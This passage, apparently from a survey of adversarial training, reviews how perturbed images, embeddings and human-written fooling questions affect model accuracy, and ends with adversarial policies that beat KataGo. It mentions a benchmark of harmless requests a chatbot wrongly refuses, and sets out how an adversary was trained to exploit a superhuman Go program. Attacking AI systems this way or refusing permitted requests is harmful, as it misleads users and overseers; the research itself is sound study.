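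The best attack strength also depended on network size. B0's accuracy fell from its best of 77.6% at ε = 1 to 77.1% at ε = 4, whereas B7's rose from 85.0% to 85.2% over the same range and reached 85.3% at ε = 6. Xie and colleagues think that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. The exact form of the attack mattered little. Removing the projection step, which keeps each pixel within ε, changed B7's accuracy by only 0.1 points, though five steps of size 1 cannot move a pixel far even without projection.

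The second set of normalisation layers mattered less for B7's ImageNet accuracy than the hypothesis suggests. With a single set, the same mixture of clean and perturbed images gave B7 an accuracy of 85.1%, 0.6 points better than ordinary training. The auxiliary set added another 0.1 points on ImageNet and 4.3 points on ImageNet-A. For B0, it added 0.9 points on ImageNet. Earlier researchers who mixed clean and perturbed images used weaker networks and a much larger perturbation budget, ε = 16, and Xie and colleagues consider both to be reasons why accuracy fell in that earlier work.

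On ResNets, an older design, training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images with one shared set of normalization layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on the 50-layer version and 1.4 points on the 200-layer version. AdvProp, which uses separate normalization layers for the two kinds of image, raised accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 points.

Xie and colleagues describe AdvProp as data augmentation that prevents overfitting. This would explain why large networks, which overfit more easily, benefit most. The team compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen edits such as rotation and shearing. Over basic augmentation alone, AutoAugment raised B7's accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9 and both together by 1.2. For B0, the smallest network, the gains were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, so adding AdvProp at ε = 4 to AutoAugment did not help.

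### Two classifiers in one network

None of these tests involved an adversary that attacks the finished network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same design, using ε = 8:

| Normalisation layers in use | Clean accuracy | Under PGD (ten steps) | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
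| One set for all images | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Two sets, main one | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Two sets, auxiliary one | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |

AdvProp deploys the network in the second row. It was slightly more accurate than a network of the same design trained only on clean images (94.0%), but it had practically no robustness, even though half of its training images were generated with PGD. The shared layers formed a robust classifier only with the auxiliary set, which AdvProp discards. The single-set network in the first row looked about as robust as the auxiliary one under PGD, but not under AutoAttack.

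These results come from small networks on small images, so the numbers may not carry over to EfficientNets on ImageNet. But I see no reason to expect robustness from the network AdvProp deploys, because training never uses its main batch-norm set to classify perturbed images.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the distribution-mismatch hypothesis. The two sets of layers differ in the statistics μ and σ and in the trained weights γ and β, and either difference could be responsible. When only γ and β were separate, the results were close to those of the full design, with 94.7% clean accuracy in one version and 51.0% accuracy under PGD in the other. When only μ and σ were separate, the network that used clean statistics had a clean accuracy of 89.2%, but its accuracy was still 49.5% under PGD and 43.0% under AutoAttack. The second γ and β were therefore the main cause of both the improvement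 in clean accuracy and the loss of robustness.

Two further checks support this. First, normalising perturbed images with the statistics of clean ones, or clean images with the statistics of perturbed ones, hardly changed the results. Second, when γ and β were the same, clean and perturbed images had similar statistics. The difference was about as large as that between clean images and images with random noise of equal size, even though at ε = 16 the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero. Earlier researchers had seen a large difference in the statistics because they compared networks with different γ and β.

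Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing the accuracy of the main and auxiliary sets on clean ImageNet images. The gap shrank from 3.4 points for B0 to 1.9 for B7. Because the two sets differ in their trained weights as well as their statistics, this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, and needs some separate weights for each. If so, any separate weights should work. They gave a network shared normalisation layers and two final layers, and at ε = 16 this again produced two versions. One had 91.4% accuracy on clean images and 2.2% under PGD, and the other had 60.7% and 28.8%.

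The two-task account fits well with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. A γ close to zero suppresses a feature, so one set of layers could use features that predict well but break easily while the other set suppresses them. On this view, AdvProp trains the network for both accuracy and robustness and then keeps the accurate version, so the conflict between the two remains.

### Coarse perturbations for vision transformers

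Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) kept the mixture of clean and perturbed images but changed the perturbation.

They worried that strong pixel attacks can destroy the object in the picture, whereas a large change in brightness can leave it recognisable. The pyramid attack therefore works at three scales. It can shift each pixel by up to 6 on a scale of 0 to 255, each tile of 16 × 16 pixels by up to 60, and each tile of 32 × 32 pixels by up to 120. The large changes are coarse blocks of light and colour, so the fine detail that identifies an object can change only slightly.

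Training with this attack raised a standard vision transformer's accuracy from 79.9% to 81.7% on ImageNet and from 29.1% to 36.8% on line drawings of the same objects. Ordinary pixel perturbations raised ImageNet accuracy only to 80.4%, and making them stronger eventually lowered it. Herrmann and colleagues report that longer ordinary training does not improve the baseline, so the extra computation alone does not account for the gain. When they pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, the gain was still 0.9 points.

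The gain depended on how training used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Transformers usually train with dropout, but the customary practice was to use it only for the clean images. The perturbed images then update the whole network, as it will later be tested, while the clean images update only parts of it. This practice gave an accuracy of 79.4%, below ordinary training. Switching off the same parts for both kinds of image gave 81.7%.

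The perturbation's structure also affected which networks gained. On MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design, pixel perturbations lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and pyramid perturbations raised it by 1.0. On a very small transformer, pixel perturbations lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when combined with strong random augmentation but raised it by 1.1 points when the augmentation was weaker, while pyramid perturbations helped in both cases.

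What does the adversary contribute to all this? Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, replaced the separate attack on each image with one pattern shared by the whole dataset. The pattern changes a little at every training step, using a gradient that the step computes anyway. On a small vision transformer:

| Training | Hours | Accuracy, weak augmentation | Accuracy, strong augmentation |
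|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| Pyramid attack on each image, 3 steps | 61.8 | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Pyramid attack on each image, 5 steps | 88.9 | 74.2% | 80.1% |
| One shared pyramid pattern | 26.6 | 74.6% | 80.3% |

The shared pattern is a far weaker attack because it cannot adapt to individual images, but it worked as well on clean images as attacking each one separately. Most of the benefit disappeared under strong augmentation, which suggests that adversarial perturbations and random edits have some of the same effects. Attacking each image separately still worked better on unusual images. On artistic renderings of objects, accuracy was 33.7% with ordinary training, 35.5% with the shared pattern and 38.6% with the five-step attack.

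Chiang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Accuracy fell to 78.1% without the clean images, well below that of ordinary training. When they removed the coarse tiles instead, accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary training at every budget they tried.

Herrmann and colleagues say they are not concerned with robustness against adversaries. Chiang and colleagues likewise aimed for clean accuracy and tolerance of unusual images, so both groups' results are evidence only about capability.

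### Perturbations from an image generator

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports gains in both accuracy and robustness. The adversary adjusts the internal settings of StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic pictures, until the classifier fails. Some settings control the layout of a scene and others its colours or fine detail. Training uses only the adversarial pictures that fool the classifier within ten steps, because longer searches produce unrealistic ones. Half of the training images are clean.

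On LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on clean images and from 0% to 78.4% under the generator-based attack. Accuracy was 39.4% under PGD and 52.3% under an attack that changes colours, though the network had trained against neither. A network trained only on PGD examples reached 56.7% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 81.2%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly in face classification, image segmentation and object detection.

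The labels were mostly valid. When Poursaeed and colleagues showed thousands of the altered pictures to three people each, the majority agreed with the intended label in 99.2% of cases. Because the adversary can only produce pictures that are plausible under the generator, it is somewhat like the one that hid parts of objects from detectors, in that it searches for rare but realistic examples of the task. The clean gains are only about half a point. I would also treat the robustness figures with some caution, because the tests did not include AutoAttack, which revealed the weakness of the single-set network on CIFAR-10.

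The same comparison lists AdvProp at 89.4% clean accuracy and 57.6% accuracy under PGD, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 result above. The first figure may come from the main normalisation layers and the second from the auxiliary ones, since neither set did well on both measures in the CIFAR-10 tests.

### Robust networks as a starting point

Training on perturbed images can also raise capability indirectly, through transfer learning. In transfer learning, people train a network on a large dataset such as ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust networks adapted better than standard ones on most of the twelve datasets they tried, even though robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet and more accurate ImageNet networks usually adapt better.

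They adapted the networks in two ways. The cheaper way freezes the network and trains only a new linear classifier on its final features. The other continues to train all the weights:

| Dataset | Final layer only, ordinary | Final layer only, robust | All weights, ordinary | All weights, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
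| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

With frozen weights, the robust networks scored higher on all twelve datasets, although some of the differences could be due to chance. With full training, they were equal or better on ten of the twelve. They also made better starting points for object detectors.

Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of one of their network designs from 73.7% to 56.8%, but raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy after adaptation from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks with the same ε, the more accurate ones transferred better, as usual. Robust training plausibly helps because it discourages features that people do not use, and the remaining features apply to more kinds of pictures, but Salman and colleagues regard the question as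 open.

The best ε for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was about ten times as large as for most of the other datasets. Their images are tiny and must be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network, so each original pixel covers many new ones and the classes end up farther apart. When Salman and colleagues first shrank the images in the other datasets to the same size, the datasets behaved much more alike. The best ε may also depend on how similar the classes are, since a perturbation large enough to erase the difference between two aircraft models may be harmless when the task is to tell a ship from a frog.

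A robust network adapted to a new task keeps only part of its robustness. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) compared networks that started from a robust ImageNet model with networks trained adversarially on the new task. The transferred networks were considerably more accurate on clean images but less robust. With very few training images per class, they were both more accurate and more robust, which fits the earlier evidence that robustness needs more data than accuracy does.

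### FreeLB: perturbed word embeddings

A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. An adversary can change these numbers by small amounts, as it can with pixels, but it cannot do this to the words themselves. FreeLB, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, perturbs the embeddings while a language model is being adapted to a task and keeps each sentence's original label.

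FreeLB starts from a random perturbation and takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, keeping the whole perturbation within a fixed length. Ordinary PGD training uses only the last perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB also collects the gradient with respect to the weights at every step, with almost no extra computation, and updates the weights once with the average, so the model trains on both weak and strong versions of each attack.

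GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score of BERT-base, a small language model of the time, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. In 2020, Gan and colleagues extended the idea to models that handle both images and text. Their method, VILLA, perturbs the embeddings of both during pre-training and adaptation, and improved results on several benchmarks, including ones that test answering questions about pictures.

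Unlike with EfficientNets, the larger language model gained less, though it also had less room to improve. FreeLB needed no separate normalisation layers because these language models normalise each input on its own, without using batch statistics.

The GLUE scores measure capability. They provide little evidence about robustness to an adversary who writes text, because a perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any word that someone could type. Researchers have since used attacks on embeddings to train language models to refuse harmful requests.

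### Whether random noise would do as well

All these methods add altered inputs to the training data, and altered inputs of any kind might help. If random changes worked equally well, the adversary would be an expensive way of adding noise. Herrmann and colleagues ran this control for images, with random and adversarial changes of both shapes:

| Perturbation in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Line drawings |
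|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.92% | 17.48% | 29.08% |
| Random, pixels | 79.72% | 17.81% | 29.26% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.42% | 19.15% | 34.40% |
| Random, pyramid | 80.06% | 19.15% | 30.30% |
| Adversarial, pyramid | 81.71% | 22.99% | 36.77% |

Random changes made almost no difference on ImageNet. In a linear classifier like the one worked by hand earlier, random changes mostly cancel out. If all n weights have the same absolute size, an adversary shifts the score about √n times as far as random changes do. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the adversary's shift is about 388 times as large. With tiles of 32 × 32 pixels, there are only 147 values and the ratio is about 12, which may be why random pyramids did slightly better than random pixels.

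For images, then, choosing perturbations adversarially does matter, but the perturbation need not be the worst one for each image, as Chiang and colleagues show with a single shared pattern. Training images can also be usefully varied without an attack. *MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) keeps AdvProp's auxiliary normalisation layers but feeds them blends of two clean images.

The case for choosing perturbations adversarially is weaker in text. NEFTune, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues published in 2023, adds purely random noise to the embeddings while a language model learns to follow instructions. It draws each number in the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of word pieces in the text, d is the number of values in each embedding and α sets the strength. The average square of a uniform draw from this range is 1/3, so the total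 magnitude of the noise is about α/√3 regardless of the text's length.

With this one change, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset, went from 29.8% to 64.7% on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares its answers with those of a reference model. The gain is far larger than any FreeLB achieved, but the two measure different things. NEFTune seems to have changed the way the model answers more than its abilities. The answers became much longer, which language models tend to favour when judging, and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

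Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2020 by replacing the adversary in this kind of fine-tuning with random noise. Their method penalises the model when noise in the embeddings changes its predictions. On GLUE tasks it matched or beat adversarial methods with less computation. The method also changed the loss, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but it makes me doubt that FreeLB's gains depended much on finding the worst perturbation. When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a small labelled dataset, perturbations may help mainly by reducing overfitting, and random noise can do that too.

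## Questions written by people to fool a language model

Asking people to write sentences that fool a language model is the simplest way to get adversarial examples that are text rather than perturbed embeddings. People also have to supply and check the correct answers.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected a large set of examples that people wrote to fool language models at natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a passage (the premise) and a sentence (the hypothesis), and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Suppose the premise is "The museum opens at ten every day except Monday, when it stays closed." The hypothesis "Visitors can go in on Monday mornings" is a contradiction, and "Tickets cost five euros" is neutral. "The museum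 opens six days a week" is an entailment, but it could fool a model because the premise never mentions the number six.

People had also written the hypotheses in the two main earlier collections, SNLI and MNLI, but without trying to fool a model, and their writing habits revealed many of the answers. For example, they often used words like "not" and "never" in contradictions. The task can't be done without the premise, but when Nie and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, it still classified 71.8% of SNLI's test pairs and 62.0% of MNLI's correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

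### How a round works

Each round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI) went as follows:

1. A paid writer received a premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The writer saw the probability that the current model gave to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, the writer explained why they thought it had failed, and two other people labelled the pair. If they disagreed, a third person decided. Pairs without agreement were dropped.
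4. The researchers trained a new model on all the data so far and started the next round with new premises.

The test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check. The training sets also include the failed attempts, whose labels nobody checked.

| Round | Model to fool | Training pairs | Test pairs | Pairs that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
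| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two. On Wikipedia passages alone, the writers' success rate at fooling the model fell to 6.9%. A linguist who reviewed 500 pairs per round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

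### Effect on older benchmarks

To measure the effect of the new data, Nie and colleagues replaced some of the SNLI and MNLI training pairs with ANLI pairs and kept the total number fixed. RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out pairs was:

| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Same number of pairs, some from ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

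RoBERTa thus became more robust to this kind of writer without losing ordinary accuracy, though it gained hardly any. Nie and colleagues reported record scores on SNLI and MNLI, but RoBERTa came within 0.3 points of those scores without any ANLI data. The smaller BERT lost 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on MNLI when they added all three rounds of ANLI to its training data.

Without the ordinary data in the mixture, accuracy was lower on ordinary test sets. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI, compared with 92.6% and 90.8% when trained with SNLI and MNLI.

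On a separate set of stress tests, accuracy rose most on numerical reasoning, from 62.1% to 80.6%. Writers had relied on numbers in more than 30% of the pairs the linguist examined from the first two rounds. Accuracy on the negation test barely changed.

### A randomised comparison

ANLI gave its writers a model to fool, but it also differs from SNLI and MNLI in other ways, such as having longer premises and paying writers a bonus for success. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of the model by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and marked each answer in the text.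 They also received the same base pay, and writers who faced a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

From these questions, Kaushik and colleagues built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions per passage. One set contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another contained questions drawn at random from the same writers, whether or not they had fooled it. The third came from the writers without a model. The table gives the share of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set of about 11,300 questions:

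| Test set | Fooled BERT | Random, same writers | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions | 41.6% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on the adversarial data improved results on the first two test sets, which earlier researchers had also collected by trying to fool a model, but worsened them on most of the others. Of twelve existing question-answering datasets, six of which are in the table, DROP was the only one on which training with questions that fooled BERT worked better than training with ordinary questions.

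When 23,100 older questions were added to the training data, the ordinary questions still gave better results than the fooling questions on eleven of the twelve datasets. But the fooling questions caused almost no loss on held-out questions from the same source as the older ones, where RoBERTa scored 72.6% with the fooling questions in the mixture and 73.0% with the ordinary ones. This may be why Nie and colleagues saw no harm, since they measured ordinary accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, which were both part of the training mixture.

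One cause of the harm is a skew in what people asked. BERT was apparently good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided asking about them. Of the 1,130 held-out questions in each group, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. In samples of 100, more of the adversarial questions needed numerical reasoning. This fits the gain on DROP, where BERT-like models had done poorly on numbers.

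Kaushik and colleagues also found that the random selection usually gave better results than the questions that had fooled the model. They concluded that the writers' attempt to fool a model matters more than their success. Wrong labels may also contribute. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one counts as fooled, so selecting the questions that fooled the model also selects mislabeled ones, as hard example mining does. Other people checked only about 20% of the questions in this study, although the researchers discarded all the work of writers who made too many errors. In ANLI, pairs that had fooled the model and passed the check were much more useful for training than unchecked ones, especially in the later rounds.

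### Twenty rounds on ten passages

One round may be too few, because the data then cover the weaknesses that writers happened to find first. Retraining the model many times should force writers to look for others. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* on a much smaller problem, with only ten passages from out-of-copyright books and two labels, entailed or not. Writers produced 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds in each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa model, and with a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. After at least three other people had labelled each hypothesis, about 7,000 remained per condition.

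For the main test, eight researchers wrote about 980 new hypotheses about the same passages. They aimed to make them challenging, but had no model to fool. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but its benefit then levelled off while adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained condition reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%.

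The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones, and their wording was less of a guide to the correct label. A model that saw only the hypotheses labeled 69.7% of the adversarial ones correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones. Each adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run.

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

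| | Randomised question answering | Twenty-round NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Label checks | About 20% of questions | Every hypothesis |
| Main ordinary tests | Other datasets, with other passages | New hypotheses about the same ten passages |

Retraining the model explains only part of the advantage, because the data written against the fixed model also beat the ordinary data after 20 rounds. Coverage probably matters more. With hundreds of examples per passage, ordinary writers start to repeat themselves, and having to fool a model pushes them to write something new. With three examples per passage, there is little repetition to avoid, and the skew towards odd questions does more harm.

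The choice of tests matters at least as much. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on MNLI and HANS, another NLI dataset, the models trained on each of the three kinds of new data were about as accurate as the original model, which had none of that data. Twenty rounds improved ordinary performance on the ten passages, but not on other texts. Wallace and colleagues hope that doing the same for many more passages would produce a generally better model. That would take an enormous number of examples at 700 per passage, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

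### One model's peculiar errors

Writers who see a model's answers may learn to exploit its quirks instead of finding questions that are hard for models in general. The resulting data would be of little use once a better model was available.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured how specific errors are to the model that made them. It collected three sets of 10,000 training questions about Wikipedia passages, one for each model the questions had fooled. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older network without large-scale pretraining. The original RoBERTa model got none of the test questions written against it exactly right. A second RoBERTa, trained on the same data with a different random start, got 16% right, so about a sixth of the errors were specific to one training run.

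Most of what the writers found was more general. The next table gives RoBERTa's score after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The score measures how far the words of its answers overlap with those of the correct ones, and the maximum is 100:

| Training questions | SQuAD (ordinary) | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
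| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool the much weaker BiDAF helped it with its hardest questions almost as much as training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. It also lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions much less (2.8 points, compared with 10.7). When Bartolo and colleagues added each adversarial set to the full SQuAD training data, which is about nine times as large, the drop disappeared. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on ordinary questions when trained on SQuAD alone, and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any of the three adversarial sets added.

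Training BiDAF itself on the questions that had fooled it lowered its score on ordinary questions from 54.3 to 20.9 and did not improve its score on adversarial ones. Very small image classifiers failed in a similar way when Mądry and colleagues trained them only on PGD examples.

The marked answers were less reliable for questions written against stronger models. Other people could confirm the marked answer for 88% of the held-out questions written against BiDAF, 85% against BERT and 83% against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed the unconfirmed questions from the test sets but left most such questions in the training data, which may explain some of the larger loss from training on questions written against stronger models. Attacks on robust image classifiers have a similar problem.

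The NLI experiments give similar evidence of transfer. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, each attempt by a writer faced a RoBERTa model chosen at random from a group, so exploiting a quirk of one model would not have worked reliably. The models still scored below chance on the resulting test sets. After collecting their data, Wallace and colleagues used it to train a newer model, ALBERT, which reached 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the data from the retrained condition, or 16% fewer errors. The reduction was 26% for RoBERTa, the model the writers had been trying to fool, so some of the benefit was specific to that model.

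All these models date from 2020 or earlier. The experiments suggest that adversarial questions may remain useful for a generation or two of models, but do not test whether training on such questions would improve a large language model from 2026.

### Models as writers and checkers

Human writers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a program trained on human-written adversarial questions to produce many more. It picks a passage and a possible answer, generates a question, and filters or relabels the result. Training on these questions raised the best score on an adversarial test set by 3.7 points. People fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without the generated questions. Accuracy also rose on nine of the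 twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used, so ordinary performance improved along with robustness. The larger amount of data and the filtering may both have contributed.

Large language models can now check the labels as well as write the questions. In *VAULT* (2025), one language model writes hypotheses to fool a small NLI model, three others check the labels, and the small model trains on the pairs that pass. Automating both steps makes it practical to run many rounds. However, the three checkers may make the same mistakes as each other or as the model that writes the hypotheses, and any false label they all accept would enter the training data.

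Models can also filter questions without writing them. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) traces this approach to 2019, when the makers of WinoGrande used an algorithm to remove bias from 44,000 problems about what a pronoun refers to, so that models could not solve them by word association. More recent work generates questions that target other kinds of failure. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), a language model writes harmless requests that a particular chatbot is likely to refuse.

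### Adversarial NLI in 2026

ANLI has stayed difficult for longer than most benchmarks of its time. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on it without training them for the task. The models' average accuracy over the three rounds ranged from 51.4% to 77.9%, compared with 56.1% for the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI. These scores probably understate what current systems can do, because the comparison left out the leading models of late 2026 and seven of the eight models had to answer without reasoning first. The eighth, Grok 4.7, scored highest, but on a smaller sample.

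Adding ordinary training data seems to help little. According to *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), 600,000 additional training pairs from MNLI and a fact-checking dataset raised accuracy on ANLI by 0.6 points.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted every noun from the test pairs to check whether the writers had removed the shortcuts. Without nouns, many pairs are impossible for a person to label, so a model that still does well must be using other cues. An ordinarily trained RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to about 73%, while the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' model on ANLI fell from 56.1% to about 39%, not far above chance. The seven language models that answered directly also lost more on ANLI, where they kept only 14% to 29% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 36% to 70% on MNLI.

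Removing shortcuts does not by itself make questions hard. For the same study, two language models were told to write new pairs that avoid the best-known giveaways, but they did not have to fool a model. Volunteers then checked the labels, and only pairs on which they agreed with the intended label were kept. All eight language models classified at least 93% of the remaining pairs correctly. The check may have made the set easier, but ANLI's test pairs had to pass a similar one and are still much harder.

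## KataGo: a superhuman player with exploitable errors

A program that plays a two-player game can produce its own hard examples by playing against itself. The positions it faces become harder as it improves, because its opponent improves too. KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, became far stronger than any human this way. But in 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in nearly every game, even though it lost to human amateurs.

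### How self-play supplies training examples

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo runs Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

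*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, describes how this kind of training turns games into examples:

1. The network plays both sides. For each position, the search visits a move more often if the policy output favours it or if the positions after it look good.
2. The program plays the move with the most visits.
3. Training adjusts the policy output towards the share of visits that each move received.
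4. Training adjusts the value output towards the final result of the game.

Suppose the policy output gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a 600-visit search visits them 120, 420 and 60 times. The program plays the second move, and training pushes the probabilities towards 20%, 70% and 10%. The next search then starts from better guesses. The search and the rules of the game supply the labels, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

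Self-play made KataGo a very strong player. Wu (2019) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, after 19 days of self-play on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

### Why a strong player should be hard to exploit

Go is a zero-sum game in which the whole task is to beat an opponent, so *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) calls resistance to adversaries the key design objective of a Go program. For an image classifier, whose ordinary task involves no opponent, such resistance is an extra demand. A perfect Go player would do as well as possible against both ordinary opponents and adversaries. The rules also limit what an adversary can do, so researchers don't have to choose a perturbation budget.

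Some theory supports this hope. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who keeps switching to whatever beats the latest opponent will cycle through the same three moves. Other researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among strong players of real games. If so, a program that beats professionals should also beat anyone who loses to amateurs.

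### An adversary that loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The training resembled KataGo's own, with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

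The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computation that KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

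They repeated the attack on the repaired program and got a second adversary, which had found a much deeper flaw. Its training took about 14% of KataGo's computation. It also beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search made the attack less reliable, but it was not a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows come from only 50 games each.

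The second adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. It then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. An amateur in KataGo's place would capture the small group inside first.

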